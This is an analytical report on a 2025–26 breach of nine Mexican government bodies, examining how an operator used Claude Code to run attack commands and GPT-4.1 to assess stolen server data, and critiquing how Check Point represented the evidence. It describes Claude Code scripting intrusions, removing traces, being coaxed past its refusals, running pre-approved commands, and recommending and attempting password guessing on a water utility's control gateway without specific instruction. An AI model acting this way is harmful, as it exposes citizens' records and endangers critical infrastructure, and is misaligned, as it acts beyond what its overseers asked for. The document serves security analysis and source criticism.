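# The use of Claude Code and GPT-4.1 together in the 2026 Mexican government breach

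## What happened in the breach, and which AI systems were used?

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into the computer systems of nine Mexican government bodies and copied a very large number of personal records: tax files, birth and marriage entries, vehicle registrations and patient records. Two commercial AI systems did much of the technical work. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude Code to help carry out the break-ins and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse technical information about the victims' servers, rather than the citizens' records stored on them. Security researchers call this pairing a dual-AI workflow.

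Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security, which found the intruder's files and logs on servers the intruder had been using. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the breach. Most later accounts describe a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a "small group". This report uses "the operator" for either. Gambit's researchers said early on that they did not think a foreign government was involved.

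### The period and the victims

Preparation seems to have begun in November 2025, with the first major activity in late December, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of Gambit's full technical report. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* dates one early working session with Claude Code to 27 December. The federal tax authority was the first target. Trend Micro, a security company that found an exposed server belonging to the same operator, reports in *Vibe Hacking* that six Mexican government bodies had been victims by 4 January, nine days into the campaign. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, also dates the first break-in at Monterrey's water utility to January.

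The period from 27 December to mid-February is about seven weeks. Live Science reports two and a half months, perhaps because it counts some of the preparation.

Two of the nine victims are federal bodies, the tax authority (SAT) and the national electoral institute (INE). Two more are Mexico City's civil registry and health department. Four are state governments. In English-language coverage, "Mexico" in a list of states means the State of Mexico, which borders the capital, not the country. The ninth victim is the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, in the north. SOCRadar took the losses listed below from Gambit's report.

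| Body | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records; login credentials for its whole network; access to 305 servers |
| National electoral institute (INE) | 13,800 voter-card records; tens of millions more within reach, by estimate |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records; hundreds of judicial records; thousands of staff credentials |
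| Mexico City health department | Break-in at an email server; no record count |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property-owner records; millions of population-registry entries |
| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims; control of the machines that host the state's servers, 37 database servers among them |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
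| Tamaulipas | Break-in at the system that manages user accounts and permissions; no record count |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 vendor bid records |

These reported figures all come from Gambit's reading of the material it recovered. Hackread and Thomson Reuters give the same numbers for the tax authority, but both were relaying Gambit's findings, so their agreement adds little evidence. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and Jalisco's government denied one.

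The counts are also of records, not people. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, fewer than the number of taxpayer records alone. A civil registry holds separate entries for births, marriages and deaths, so one person can appear several times.

The operator may not have copied everything within reach. For the electoral institute, the table separates the records the operator took from a far larger number that the operator could probably have opened. For the tax authority, accounts differ on what happened to the 195 million records. SOCRadar describes them as stolen, Hackread says the operator gained access to them, and Thomson Reuters calls them "exposed".

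The tax authority and the civil registry account for nearly all of the data by volume, but volume is a poor measure of harm. Although the 17,000 Jalisco records of domestic violence victims are far fewer than the tax files, they may well be the most dangerous records on the list for the people in them.

At the tax authority, the operator did more than copy data. SOCRadar describes a service that pulled taxpayer information from the authority's live systems on request, and a system for forging official tax certificates. The forgeries looked genuine because the data in them was real and up to date. The operator also sought the private keys to Mexicans' official electronic signatures, according to Thomson Reuters. This fits the view of Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, that the operator wanted as many government identities as possible. In February, Gambit could not say what the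 operator had done with them, if anything.

In Monterrey, the operator got well into the utility's office network and then tried to reach its operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Dragos found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

Gambit's full report documented nine Mexican government organisations, but the list may be incomplete. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, had earlier counted ten agencies and a financial institution. Trend Micro describes a wider campaign by the same operator, with targets in several Latin American countries and among financial, aviation and retail companies.

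### What a coding agent does

A chatbot takes in text and gives back text. If someone asks it why a program keeps crashing, it will give an explanation and perhaps some corrected code. That person then has to put the code in the right place, run it and come back with any new error message.

A coding agent takes over those steps. Software on the user's computer sends the request to an AI model, which replies with a command. The software runs the command and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. This repeats until the job is done or the user interrupts. If an attempt fails, the software sends the error message to the model, which can try something else without waiting for a person to type the message in.

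Claude Code is an agent of this kind. It is a program that connects a computer to Claude, the model, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Programmers use it for ordinary work such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and testing the change. Trend Micro describes the same arrangement in the Mexican case, where the operator typed requests into a tool that sent them to Claude and then executed attack commands based on the model's replies.

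Early coverage, such as Knobloch's *Claude: AI chatbot used for cyberattack on Mexican government*, typically called Claude Code a chatbot, which makes it easy to miss how much it could do without a person. A chatbot can write an attack program, but a person has to run it, read the output and decide what to ask next. Claude Code could run the program itself and respond to the result while the operator watched.

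The published statistics on the attack count prompts, commands and sessions. A prompt is one instruction, of any length, that the operator typed to an AI system. An AI-executed command is an instruction to a computer, such as one to list the files in a folder, that Claude Code itself ran, according to the recovered logs. A session is one continuous working period with Claude Code, and the published counts include only sessions on victims' systems. Because an agent can run several commands on its own after a single prompt, there were about five times as many commands as prompts.

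A command is a much smaller unit than an attack. Listing a folder counts as one command, and so does trying to break into a server. A total in the thousands therefore shows how active the agent was, but not how much of that activity achieved anything.

### GPT-4.1, the API and the name "ChatGPT"

GPT-4.1 received its material by a different route, OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. A customer's program sends text to a model on OpenAI's servers, gets an answer back and then handles it as the program's author designed, for example by storing it, sorting it or passing it on. Nobody has to open a chat window or read the exchange. A company might use such a connection to sort thousands of customer emails overnight.

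The operator used a program that gathered data from the tax authority's servers and sent it to GPT-4.1, which returned written assessments in a set format. A program suits large, repetitive work like this, because entering the same data into a chat window one server at a time would have been very slow.

ChatGPT is OpenAI's consumer chat product, while GPT-4.1 is a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Much of the press called the second system in the Mexican case "ChatGPT", presumably because readers know the name. SOCRadar uses "ChatGPT" in its headline and later explains that it means the GPT-4.1 API. Live Science uses both names for the same system. Dragos refers to OpenAI's "GPT models" without a version number.

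The loose naming suggests the wrong picture of how the operator used OpenAI's technology, whose documented role was automated bulk processing. Bloomberg's first story, which Claims Journal carried as *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), described the operator turning to ChatGPT for further advice whenever Claude ran into problems, as a person might consult a second chatbot. But in the same story Simpson spoke of "thousands of detailed reports", and nobody is likely to collect that many by hand in a few weeks. The bulk processing described in the later technical accounts fits that number much better. The operator may also have put some questions to ChatGPT directly, which would be consistent with the February story.

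### How the case became public

Mexican officials said in December 2025 that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions. It is unclear whether they meant these ones.

The use of AI in the breach became public in the last week of February 2026. Live Science dates Gambit's first post to 24 February, and Bloomberg's story ran on the 25th. Gambit had found the evidence while testing new ways to observe hackers online, and it published as it launched publicly and announced $61 million in investment. As a young security company with a product to sell, it had good reason to want attention that week, though that does not make the evidence wrong. The February account put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes and the length of the campaign at roughly a month. It named eight of the nine bodies, leaving out Mexico City's health department. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had banned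 the accounts involved.

Gambit's full technical report followed on 10 April. It extended the period to mid-February, settled the list of victims and gave the detailed counts that nearly every later account repeats.

Three more security companies published reports in May. Dragos was first, on 6 May according to the date in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Gambit had asked Dragos to help with the water utility intrusion, and Dragos's analysts examined more than 350 items from it, most of them AI-written programs. Trend Micro's research group, TrendAI, was next. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Target Latin American Governments and Financial Sectors* (2026), an automated news digest, first picked up TrendAI's report late on 11 May. TrendAI had been tracking the operator under a name of its own and used the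 technical details in Gambit's report to confirm that both companies were tracking the same intruder.

Check Point, a large, long-established security company, published last. Check Point Research (2026) mentioned the case in its weekly bulletin of 25 May, and a fuller account appeared the next day in Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). By then the victims, the dates and the names of both AI systems had been public for weeks. In a companion post, Check Point credits the findings to Gambit and singles out the method as remarkable, with an operator running "two commercial AI systems in parallel" and the output of one feeding the other.

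## What did Check Point report in May 2026, and what was it based on?

Check Point Research, the company's research arm, publishes a digest every two months on how attackers are using AI. The edition for March and April 2026, dated 26 May, has a few paragraphs on the Mexican breach. It also covers several other cases, including a criminal platform that broke into systems in bulk and a phishing service with built-in AI.

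Check Point Research gives the same outline of the attack as Gambit, with one operator using two AI systems, and repeats Gambit's counts. The operator typed 1,088 prompts, and Claude Code ran 5,317 commands in response over 34 sessions. GPT-4.1's output became the basis for tasks in new Claude Code sessions. Claude refused some requests at first, but the operator got around the refusals. Check Point considers how the operator ran the campaign a more important lesson than the number of records lost.

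The digest compares the case with one from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Claude Code for espionage. Only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected that campaign, and Anthropic released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check a claim against their own records. Some independent researchers disputed the disclosure. In the Mexican case, a company with no stake in either AI system recovered the operator's own files and logs, which is a good reason to take the case seriously and the best one Check Point gives.

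### The blog post

Check Point published a shorter post for business readers, *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026), on 22 May. The digest was probably public by then too, because Check Point Research (2026) announced its release in a bulletin covering the week to 24 May.

The two texts give the same basic facts but differ in how much of the attack they attribute to the AI. The digest describes Claude Code as an "interactive exploitation assistant", while Check Point's blog post calls AI "the operational core of the attack".

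They also describe the link between the two systems differently. The digest has one sentence on it: "The GPT output was then used to task new Claude sessions." This doesn't specify who set the tasks. The operator could have read GPT-4.1's assessments, chosen a promising server and typed a prompt about it. The blog post describes the second system as "feeding instructions back into the first", automatically and in a loop, for weeks. Most readers would take this to mean that the two programs were connected with no person in between. That is a much larger claim about how automated the attack was, and nothing in the digest supports it.

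The blog post is also vaguer in ways that could mislead. Its account of the Mexican case doesn't name Claude Code or GPT-4.1. It also refers only to "harvested data", while the digest refers to "harvested server data", so a reader could easily think the second system was going through citizens' tax files.

Check Point Research (2026) first summarised the case in a bulletin of 20 April. In July, Check Point covered it in its annual *AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) and in the report's press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (Check Point, 2026). It then described the case again in a blog post about the report.

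| Text | Credit for the evidence | AI's part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin, 20 April | "Researchers", with a link to Hackread | AI-driven commands that "accelerated reconnaissance" |
| Blog post, 22 May | Gambit | "the operational core of the attack" |
| Bulletin, 25 May | Check Point's own digest | "over 5,000 automated commands" |
| Digest, 26 May | "Researchers" | "interactive exploitation assistant" |
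| Press release, 13 July | "industry reports" | Live intrusions "with minimal human direction" |
| Annual report, July | "Researchers", with a link to Gambit's report | "the primary operator rather than a background assistant" |
| Blog post on the annual report | Gambit, in a footnote | "The AI ran the operation" |

The last of these makes the strongest claim, that the human "set the architecture in motion" and the AI did the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the counts in the annual report it summarises. If the operator typed 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, that is about 32 per session, which suggests that a person was directing the work. In a passage on attack tools in the same report, Check Point Research writes more cautiously that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but does not replace the attacker's judgment.

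The July texts also introduce a total of roughly 400 million records, which is close to the sum of the tax authority's and the civil registry's records. The blog post about the annual report describes the attacker as extracting those records in one place and the operation as "exposing" them in another. A confusing sentence in the press release seems to attribute the 5,317 commands to GPT-4.1, but they were Claude Code's.

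### Whose evidence it was

Check Point did not investigate the breach. In its May texts, it does not claim to have examined the operator's servers, the logs or any victim's systems, and Gambit had already published every figure those texts give for the attack.

Hackread wrote a news article about Gambit's technical report, and Check Point's bulletin of 20 April summarized the story in two sentences and linked to that article. Check Point published the digest five weeks later. The May blog post names Gambit and the July texts lead back to Gambit's report, so Check Point was not hiding the source of the evidence. But someone who reads only the digest cannot tell which researchers did the work.

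A reader might well credit Check Point with the research. Check Point's *AI Threat Landscape Digest Resource Hub*, the web page for the series, advertises "primary research" and lists recovered attacker materials and forensic analysis of live incidents among its sources. It also lists "major research of the last months", which is the source that fits the Mexican case. The introduction to the annual report makes it even harder to tell Check Point's own research from other research. It uses the words "We documented intrusions" in a sentence about thousands of commands across dozens of sessions, which closely matches the Mexican figures. A few lines later, it refers to "criminal groups" breaching government agencies, although the case study in the same report describes one operator.

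Some of the digest comes from Check Point's own research. Its researchers watched criminal forums and measured how employees at client companies use AI tools. In January 2026 they had also exposed VoidLink, a large malware framework that one developer built with an AI coding tool in under a week. Threat digests normally mix a company's own findings with summaries of other people's.

The figure of 5,317 commands appears in Gambit's report, Hackread's article and at least four Check Point texts, but all of them rely on Gambit's count, so they amount to one source for the figure. Unlike Dragos and Trend Micro, Check Point cannot confirm any part of Gambit's account, and its texts would repeat any mistake Gambit made in reading the logs.

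### What Check Point added

Check Point's own contribution is a set of claims about what the case means, most prominently that attacks of this kind have become ordinary. The May blog post says they are in "routine criminal deployment", and the bulletin of 25 May uses almost the same words. The digest makes a weaker claim, "in-the-wild criminal deployment", which means only that real criminals have carried out such attacks on real victims.

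A couple of good cases are enough to support the digest's version. To support "routine", one would want to know how many intrusions there were in the period and how many of them used AI in this way, and the digest gives neither number. Its other main example of AI in a live operation is Bissa Scanner, the platform that broke into systems in bulk. By Check Point's own description, the AI's role in those break-ins was indirect. Claude Code helped the operator understand and improve the platform's software and decide which victims were worth more attention.

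Check Point's assessment had also changed quickly. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), dated 29 March, reported only "early signs" of AI as a working part of live attacks. It did not mention the Mexican breach, although Bloomberg had first reported it a month earlier. In the next edition, Check Point wrote that AI use had advanced from development and planning to real-time operations.

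The dates of the attacks do not support this account of a sudden advance. The Mexican operation ended in mid-February, within the period of the earlier digest, and Bissa Scanner had been running since September 2025. The main change between the two editions was that other researchers published their findings on both cases in April. Attackers may also have advanced in those two months, but these two cases are poor evidence of it.

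The March edition also has some evidence against the description "routine". On the forums that Check Point's researchers watched, most users were still asking AI models for malware as if typing into a search engine. Check Point Research fairly cautioned that capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums, so the forums may understate, by an unknown amount, how common the more advanced methods were.

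The digest also describes the operator as "financially motivated" without giving evidence such as a ransom demand, a sale of data or a payment. Gambit doubted that a foreign government was involved, but that leaves many motives besides money. The motive matters because the Mexican case is the digest's main example of a method once associated with state espionage passing to criminals looking for profit.

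The prediction that the arrangement is "almost certainly being replicated elsewhere" appears only in the blog post, as a reason to study it. The closest thing in the digest is a remark that the same Claude Code architecture keeps appearing in unrelated operations, which Check Point attributes to "operational consensus, not coincidence". That remark doesn't cover pairing Claude Code with a second company's model, which is the arrangement the blog post describes. Bissa Scanner's operator did use a second AI tool, but it also ran on a Claude model.

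The prediction is nonetheless plausible, because the pairing needs only two commercial accounts and some programming, both of which are easy to obtain. In July, Check Point's annual report mentioned attackers who had used Claude together with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. But in May the company cited no second case of the two-AI workflow, so "almost certainly" was too strong for what was then a guess.

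Other interpretations in the May texts had already been published. For example, Hackread's April account of Gambit's findings included the idea that AI let one person do the work of a team. Check Point also concedes in the digest that the attack techniques are not new, and argues that the change is in speed, scale and the range of expertise available to one person. This position is more modest than the blog post's and easier to defend.

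### The company's interest

Check Point is a listed company that sells security products and, by its own count, protects more than 100,000 organisations. In its May blog post, it presents the Mexican breach as the first case, argues that defences which wait for an alert are too slow against AI, and ends with a list of six of its products for securing AI. It went on to use the breach in a similar way on the landing page for its annual report, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, which has the headline "1 AI Operator Breached 9 Government Agencies" and an invitation to talk to one of the company's experts. The operator in the digest was a person, but the headline could equally be read as referring to the AI.

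This interest is a reason to be wary of the claims about how common, autonomous and widespread such attacks are, since those claims are the most likely to bring in customers. They also had the least evidence behind them in May. The interest gives no particular reason to doubt the figures, which came from Gambit.

Check Point says that every operation in the digest came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring, never through the victim's own defences. This claim helps its sales pitch, but it has reasonable support. The Mexican case mostly fits, since Gambit found the evidence on the operator's servers. Some victims may have noticed an intruder, if these were the breaches that Mexican officials were investigating in December, but the annual report claims only that no victim detected the use of AI.

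Such cases include only attackers who made mistakes, so the operators that Check Point describes may be more careless than most, and their methods may not be typical. Even if the victims' defences failed to spot the AI, Check Point's might not have done better. The blog post gives no evidence that any of the six products would have stopped this operator.

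## What did Claude Code do?

Claude Code did most of the hands-on technical work in the breach. It wrote attack programs, ran commands on victims' machines, mapped their networks and helped the operator move between machines. Dragos calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion, while Trend Micro describes an assistant that the operator supervised. Both companies examined material the operator left behind. Their descriptions are compatible, because an assistant can carry out nearly every technical step of a job that someone else defines.

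### Writing programs and running them

Gambit recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts, which are short programs that automate tasks. The passage of its report that Hackread quotes lists 301 in Bash and 113 in Python. Bash is mainly used to combine ordinary operating-system commands, so nearly three-quarters of the scripts may have been fairly simple automation, like the scripts system administrators write every day. The collection's uses included extracting data, trying stolen passwords and removing traces of the intrusion. Gambit also counted 20 programs that each exploited a different, publicly catalogued software flaw.

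Claude Code may not have written all of these, although AI had written most of the items that Dragos examined. Trend Micro concluded that AI had probably helped write a program that gave the operator lasting access to victims' machines. The program had comments explaining the code, notes on what had changed since an earlier version, emoji in its messages and flawless error handling, though a careful human programmer might leave some of these signs too. Trend Micro also had the operator's conversations with Claude Code, which are better evidence. In them, the operator assigns Claude Code to write other attack programs.

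Claude spent much of its programming work revising the operator's tools. Dragos describes it improving them throughout the intrusion in response to failures. One of these tools, which controlled compromised machines remotely, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. Claude also wrote a far larger program of about 17,000 lines, which the operator used, among other things, to pass server data to GPT-4.1.

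Once the operator had a foothold in a victim's systems, Claude Code read configuration files and logs, checked which security products were running, searched databases for login details and copied data out, according to Trend Micro. It also scanned internal networks for other machines. To widen the operator's access, it tried to gain administrator rights, reused passwords from earlier in the intrusion and set up connections through compromised machines to others behind them.

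The operator also had Claude Code keep notes on each victim, recording what it had done and found. A coding agent doesn't normally remember earlier sessions, so the notes let it continue unfinished work in a new one. Several of the 34 sessions in Gambit's logs could therefore be part of one long intrusion rather than separate attacks.

Claude also gave the operator advice. VentureBeat reports that the operator kept asking Claude where else to find government identities and which other systems to target. Simpson told the outlet that Claude had produced thousands of reports naming the internal targets to attack next and the credentials to use, but Gambit's later technical report attributes such reports to GPT-4.1.

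### Prompts, commands and sessions

The logs contain 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands across 34 sessions, or about 4.9 commands per prompt. An average session had 32 prompts and 156 commands, and there were roughly five sessions a week.

The number of commands per prompt is the best indicator of how much the operator delegated. An ordinary chatbot would have run none, while an agent that carried out a whole break-in after one instruction might have run hundreds or thousands. Claude Code ran 4.9 commands per prompt, so the operator seems to have been giving it small jobs, such as finding out what a server was for, and checking the result before typing the next prompt.

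The average of about five commands per prompt doesn't show how evenly the commands were spread. Each prompt could have led to four to six commands. Alternatively, 1,000 of the prompts could have led to one command each, and the other 88 to 4,317 commands, or about 49 apiece. In that case, Claude Code would have done most of its work in long stretches on its own.

Some prompts probably led to no commands. SOCRadar notes that the operator asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems, and Claude refused some requests. The prompts that did lead to commands therefore probably averaged more than 4.9 each.

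Retries can inflate the count of commands, so a problem that Claude Code never solved could produce more commands than one it solved on the first try. SOCRadar reproduces a log in which Claude edited a single attack program eight times in seven minutes. The count can also understate the activity, because one command can start a program that contacts every machine on a network.

Claude Code ordinarily asks its user for permission before it runs many kinds of command, but SOCRadar reports that the operator had approved certain kinds before the attack began. Each advance approval removed a point at which a person would have checked what the agent was about to do. A high number of commands per prompt can therefore come from the convenience of approving commands in advance as easily as from great trust in the agent's judgment.

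The conversations that Trend Micro found are better evidence of how closely the operator supervised Claude Code than the ratios are. They show that the operator "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent", but watched its work and interrupted to correct it when it went off course. However, the break-ins that Trend Micro dates from these conversations all happened in the first nine days, and the campaign continued for another six weeks. The operator may have supervised less closely later, after gaining more experience of what Claude Code could do.

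In at least one case, Claude Code appears to have acted without a specific request at the time. After gaining full control of a server at Mexico City's civil registry, it collected stored password data and removed traces of the intrusion, according to Check Point Research. These steps matched written guidance the operator had supplied earlier, so the idea can't be credited to Claude alone. The example also shows a weakness in counting prompts, since one instruction can shape many later sessions.

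### The 75% figure

According to SOCRadar, Gambit also estimated that Claude Code carried out about 75% of the "remote command execution", meaning the commands run on victims' machines from a distance. Hackread similarly attributes to it 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. Live Science describes the figure as about 75% of "the remote hack activity", which a reader could easily take to mean three-quarters of the whole attack.

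The figure doesn't support that reading because it is a share of commands, not of the time spent or the successful break-ins. It leaves out the preparation in November, the choice of victims, GPT-4.1's analysis and anything the operator did with the data afterwards.

If the 5,317 logged commands are the 75% that Gambit says Claude Code ran, there were about 7,100 commands in total, and Claude Code did not run about 1,800 of them. These are rough estimates, because Gambit may have calculated the percentage from a different set of records.

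The remaining quarter presumably includes commands that the operator typed and others that conventional software sent. Trend Micro describes the operator using ordinary scanning programs to look for weaknesses in victims' servers, which doesn't require AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the operator broke into several victims by manual hacking, but also says that AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work. These statements can both be true, because breaking in may take only a few commands while the search that follows takes hundreds. Claude Code would then account for nearly all the commands in the log, even though a person had taken the step that the rest depended on.

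The 75% figure could also understate the AI's contribution. If the operator launched a program that Claude had written, the command would be counted as the operator's. Whether the figure is too high or too low depends on what it is used to measure, so it is safest to use it only to support the claim that Claude Code issued most of the commands on victims' systems.

### The Monterrey water utility

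The operator broke into the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility in January 2026, then gave Claude one broad instruction to gather information about the systems on it. Claude surveyed the network and found a server that acted as a gateway to the utility's operational technology.

A utility might use such a gateway so that office staff can see readings from its pumps or reservoirs without going to a control room. According to Dragos, the software on this server offered control as well as monitoring, through a web page available only inside the utility. A successful login could therefore have been serious, though it is unclear how much an intruder could have done with it.

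The operator had not asked Claude to look for operational technology, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which draws on Dragos's full report. Claude classified the server as a valuable target because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended that the operator prioritize it. Claude noticed that a single password protected the login page, consulted the manufacturer's documentation and ran two rounds of automated password guessing.

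Every attempt failed, and the operator went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the operator reached any control system or could see into the utility's industrial network.

Claude picked out an important server and suggested an attack on it, which was a fairly natural continuation of its task. The operator had already told it to explore the network, in the middle of a campaign whose whole purpose was to break into things. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the web page for the full report, emphasises "what the AI did without being asked" and counts the first work on a way in as part of this. The same page also makes the more precise claim that there was no prompting specific to industrial systems.

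SecurityWeek also reports that Claude recommended the password attack before carrying it out, which suggests that the operator had a chance to say no. The operator may have approved the attempt in a prompt, or may just have let Claude continue. If Claude went ahead without approval, that would be considerably more worrying than Claude noticing the server, because the agent would have started a new line of attack on a water supplier by itself.

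Dragos's blog post says that the operator "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems, while its page for the full report says that the operator had none. The evidence can support only the first claim, because someone who understood such systems well might still have left the survey of the network to Claude, and the logs would look much the same.

The episode is good evidence that a general-purpose model can recognise industrial equipment that an intruder was not looking for. Most people who break into office networks have no interest in pumps or valves and might overlook an industrial server. Jay Deen, a Dragos analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had quickly made sense of an unfamiliar environment and begun to develop plausible ways in. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion only requires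 Claude to have recognised a commercial product with public documentation and known what such products are for.

Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further in the same article, saying that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey case can't show that, because Claude found a possible way into the control system but failed to get in. To test whether AI can replace that expertise, Claude would have had to help the operator understand the controls, or even interfere with the water supply, once inside.

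Dragos itself is more cautious, saying that it has not seen AI independently carry out attacks on industrial systems and that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to those systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, an alert from the water sector's information-sharing body, similarly describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". The alert summarises Dragos's findings, so it is not independent evidence.

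The office network may also have been a harder target than the coverage suggests. Dragos calls the intrusion there a "significant compromise", but SOCRadar, working from Gambit's report, says the network resisted several attempts to spread through it, largely because the utility had kept its software up to date and managed its passwords well. The two accounts agree that the operator got in but differ on how far. The reported loss of about 8,500 procurement and bidding records, tiny for this campaign, fits SOCRadar's version better.

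## What did GPT-4.1 do with the stolen data?

GPT-4.1 wrote reports on how the tax authority's servers worked and how an intruder could use them, based on technical data that Claude's program sent it from those servers. Gambit counted 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. No published account shows the model reading any of the 195 million taxpayer records.

The reports were in Spanish, according to Dragos, which is weak evidence that the operator meant to read at least some of them. Claude Code could have used English reports just as well, but the operator wrote to Claude in Spanish, according to Claims Journal, and a model normally answers in the language of the request.

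It is unclear why there were so many reports per server. SOCRadar lists five kinds of data that the program collected, and one report per server for each kind would have totalled only 1,525. The program may have divided the data more finely or analysed some servers several times. If it repeated analyses, many reports would largely duplicate earlier ones, and the total would overstate how much the operator learned.

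SOCRadar gives 305 as both the number of tax authority servers the operator accessed and the number the model analysed. The operator may have had the model analyse every server they accessed. But Gambit may have arrived at the number accessed by counting the servers that had reports, in which case the matching figures are not evidence that every accessed server was analysed.

GPT-4.1 may also have analysed other victims' servers. Dragos investigated only the break-in at Monterrey's water utility, and it describes OpenAI's models processing data collected in that intrusion but gives no count. SOCRadar assigns all 305 servers to the tax authority, so any reports on the utility would presumably be in addition to the 2,597. However, Dragos may have learned what the models did from the program's code, without seeing any reports on the utility.

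### Server data and citizens' records

Many accounts, including Paganini's, say that GPT-4.1 processed or analysed "stolen data". The phrase is accurate, because the operator had also stolen the server data that the model processed. But in an article about 195 million taxpayer records, most readers will assume that the phrase refers to tax files.

Live Science says the operator used ChatGPT to make sense of "stolen documents". It also says the operator used more than 1,000 prompts to sort through a huge number of files and decide what to steal. Those prompts went to Claude Code and were separate from GPT-4.1's bulk analysis.

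According to SOCRadar, the data covered the programs running on each server, its open network ports, its settings, and the login credentials and digital keys stored on it. This is information about the tax authority's computers rather than about taxpayers. The running programs show what a server is for, and the open ports show which services other machines can connect to. Settings often name the databases a server uses. Credentials and keys may let an intruder log in to other machines.

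Giving the taxpayer records to a language model would also have served little purpose, because they were already in databases, where an ordinary query can find every taxpayer in a given city or above a given income. If the 2,597 reports had covered all 195 million records, each would have covered about 75,000 on average, which doesn't fit Hackread's description of reports explaining how the government's servers were set up.

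For comparison, Check Point Research's digest describes EvilTokens, a criminal service that used AI models to read victims' documents. The service passed up to 5,000 stolen emails to one model, which extracted account numbers, payment deadlines and who reported to whom. A second model used the results to draft fraudulent emails in the victim's style. Nobody has described GPT-4.1 doing anything like this in the Mexican case.

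Citizens' data could still have reached GPT-4.1. Dragos says the program that passed data to the model could also open databases, so it could probably have sent citizens' records if the operator had wanted. Server settings and logs can also contain a few names or email addresses by accident. Ruling this out would require checking everything the program sent to the model, and that material is not public.

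The server data was sensitive because it included working passwords and keys from a national tax authority, some of which presumably belonged to staff. The program sent these credentials to the servers of OpenAI, an American company. It is unclear how long OpenAI kept them.

### What the reports contained

Portnox, which sells software for controlling access to networks, gives the fullest description of the reports' contents. It says the reports scored each system on how useful it would be for reaching other systems, and included paths for further attacks. Portnox was using the breach to promote its own product, but its description fits what Gambit had said in February.

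Curtis Simpson of Gambit told Bloomberg that "it produced thousands of detailed reports that included ready-to-execute plans". The reports described the servers, and the plans listed which internal targets the human operator should attack next and which credentials to use. For example, a report might have identified an ordinary-looking server that held the password to an important database, and recommended using that password.

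News outlets disagreed about which AI system Simpson meant by "it". In the Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried, the quotation directly followed a paragraph on ChatGPT. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* replaced "it" with "[ChatGPT]". Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* put the quotation in a passage about Claude, before mentioning ChatGPT.

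Security Boulevard's reading is probably right, since Gambit's technical report attributes the 2,597 reports to OpenAI's model. Engadget's article is also less reliable on what Gambit said, since it reported that the company suggested a link to a foreign government, when Bloomberg had reported the opposite. But Claude also advised the operator on targets, so Simpson may have been thinking of both systems.

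According to Bloomberg, the operator consulted ChatGPT on how to move through the networks, which credentials would open which systems, and how likely the operation was to be detected. Later descriptions of the reports include the first two subjects but not the third, so it may have come from separate questions. Any estimate of the risk of detection would have been partly guesswork, because data from a server can show which security products are running on it but not whether anyone is monitoring their warnings.

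In the published accounts, GPT-4.1 only wrote the "ready-to-execute" plans. The operator, or Claude Code on the operator's instructions, still had to carry them out.

### Why the analysis mattered

An intruder who gets into a large organisation's network usually doesn't know what most of the machines do. One server may hold the main taxpayer database, while another runs a forgotten test website. SOCRadar points out that working out which is which often slows attackers down.

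If an experienced analyst needed an hour to understand each server, the 305 servers would take nearly eight 40-hour weeks. The whole campaign lasted only about seven weeks, so an operator doing this work alone would have had no time left for the break-ins at the other eight bodies. The operator could instead have recruited several people who knew the technology and were willing to commit a crime, but any of them might have exposed the others.

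GPT-4.1 spared the operator from reading most of the stolen data. Hackread reports that AI mapped unfamiliar networks as targets within a few hours, and Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million* credits AI with letting one operator process large volumes of data unusually quickly. Both outlets were relaying Gambit's findings.

Trend Micro makes a similar point from material it found itself. It says AI agents could pick out usernames, internal addresses and passwords left in files from settings, program code and logs almost immediately. People used to do this slowly by hand. But its account of the operator names only Claude, so it is evidence that current models can do this kind of work, not that GPT-4.1 did it well here.

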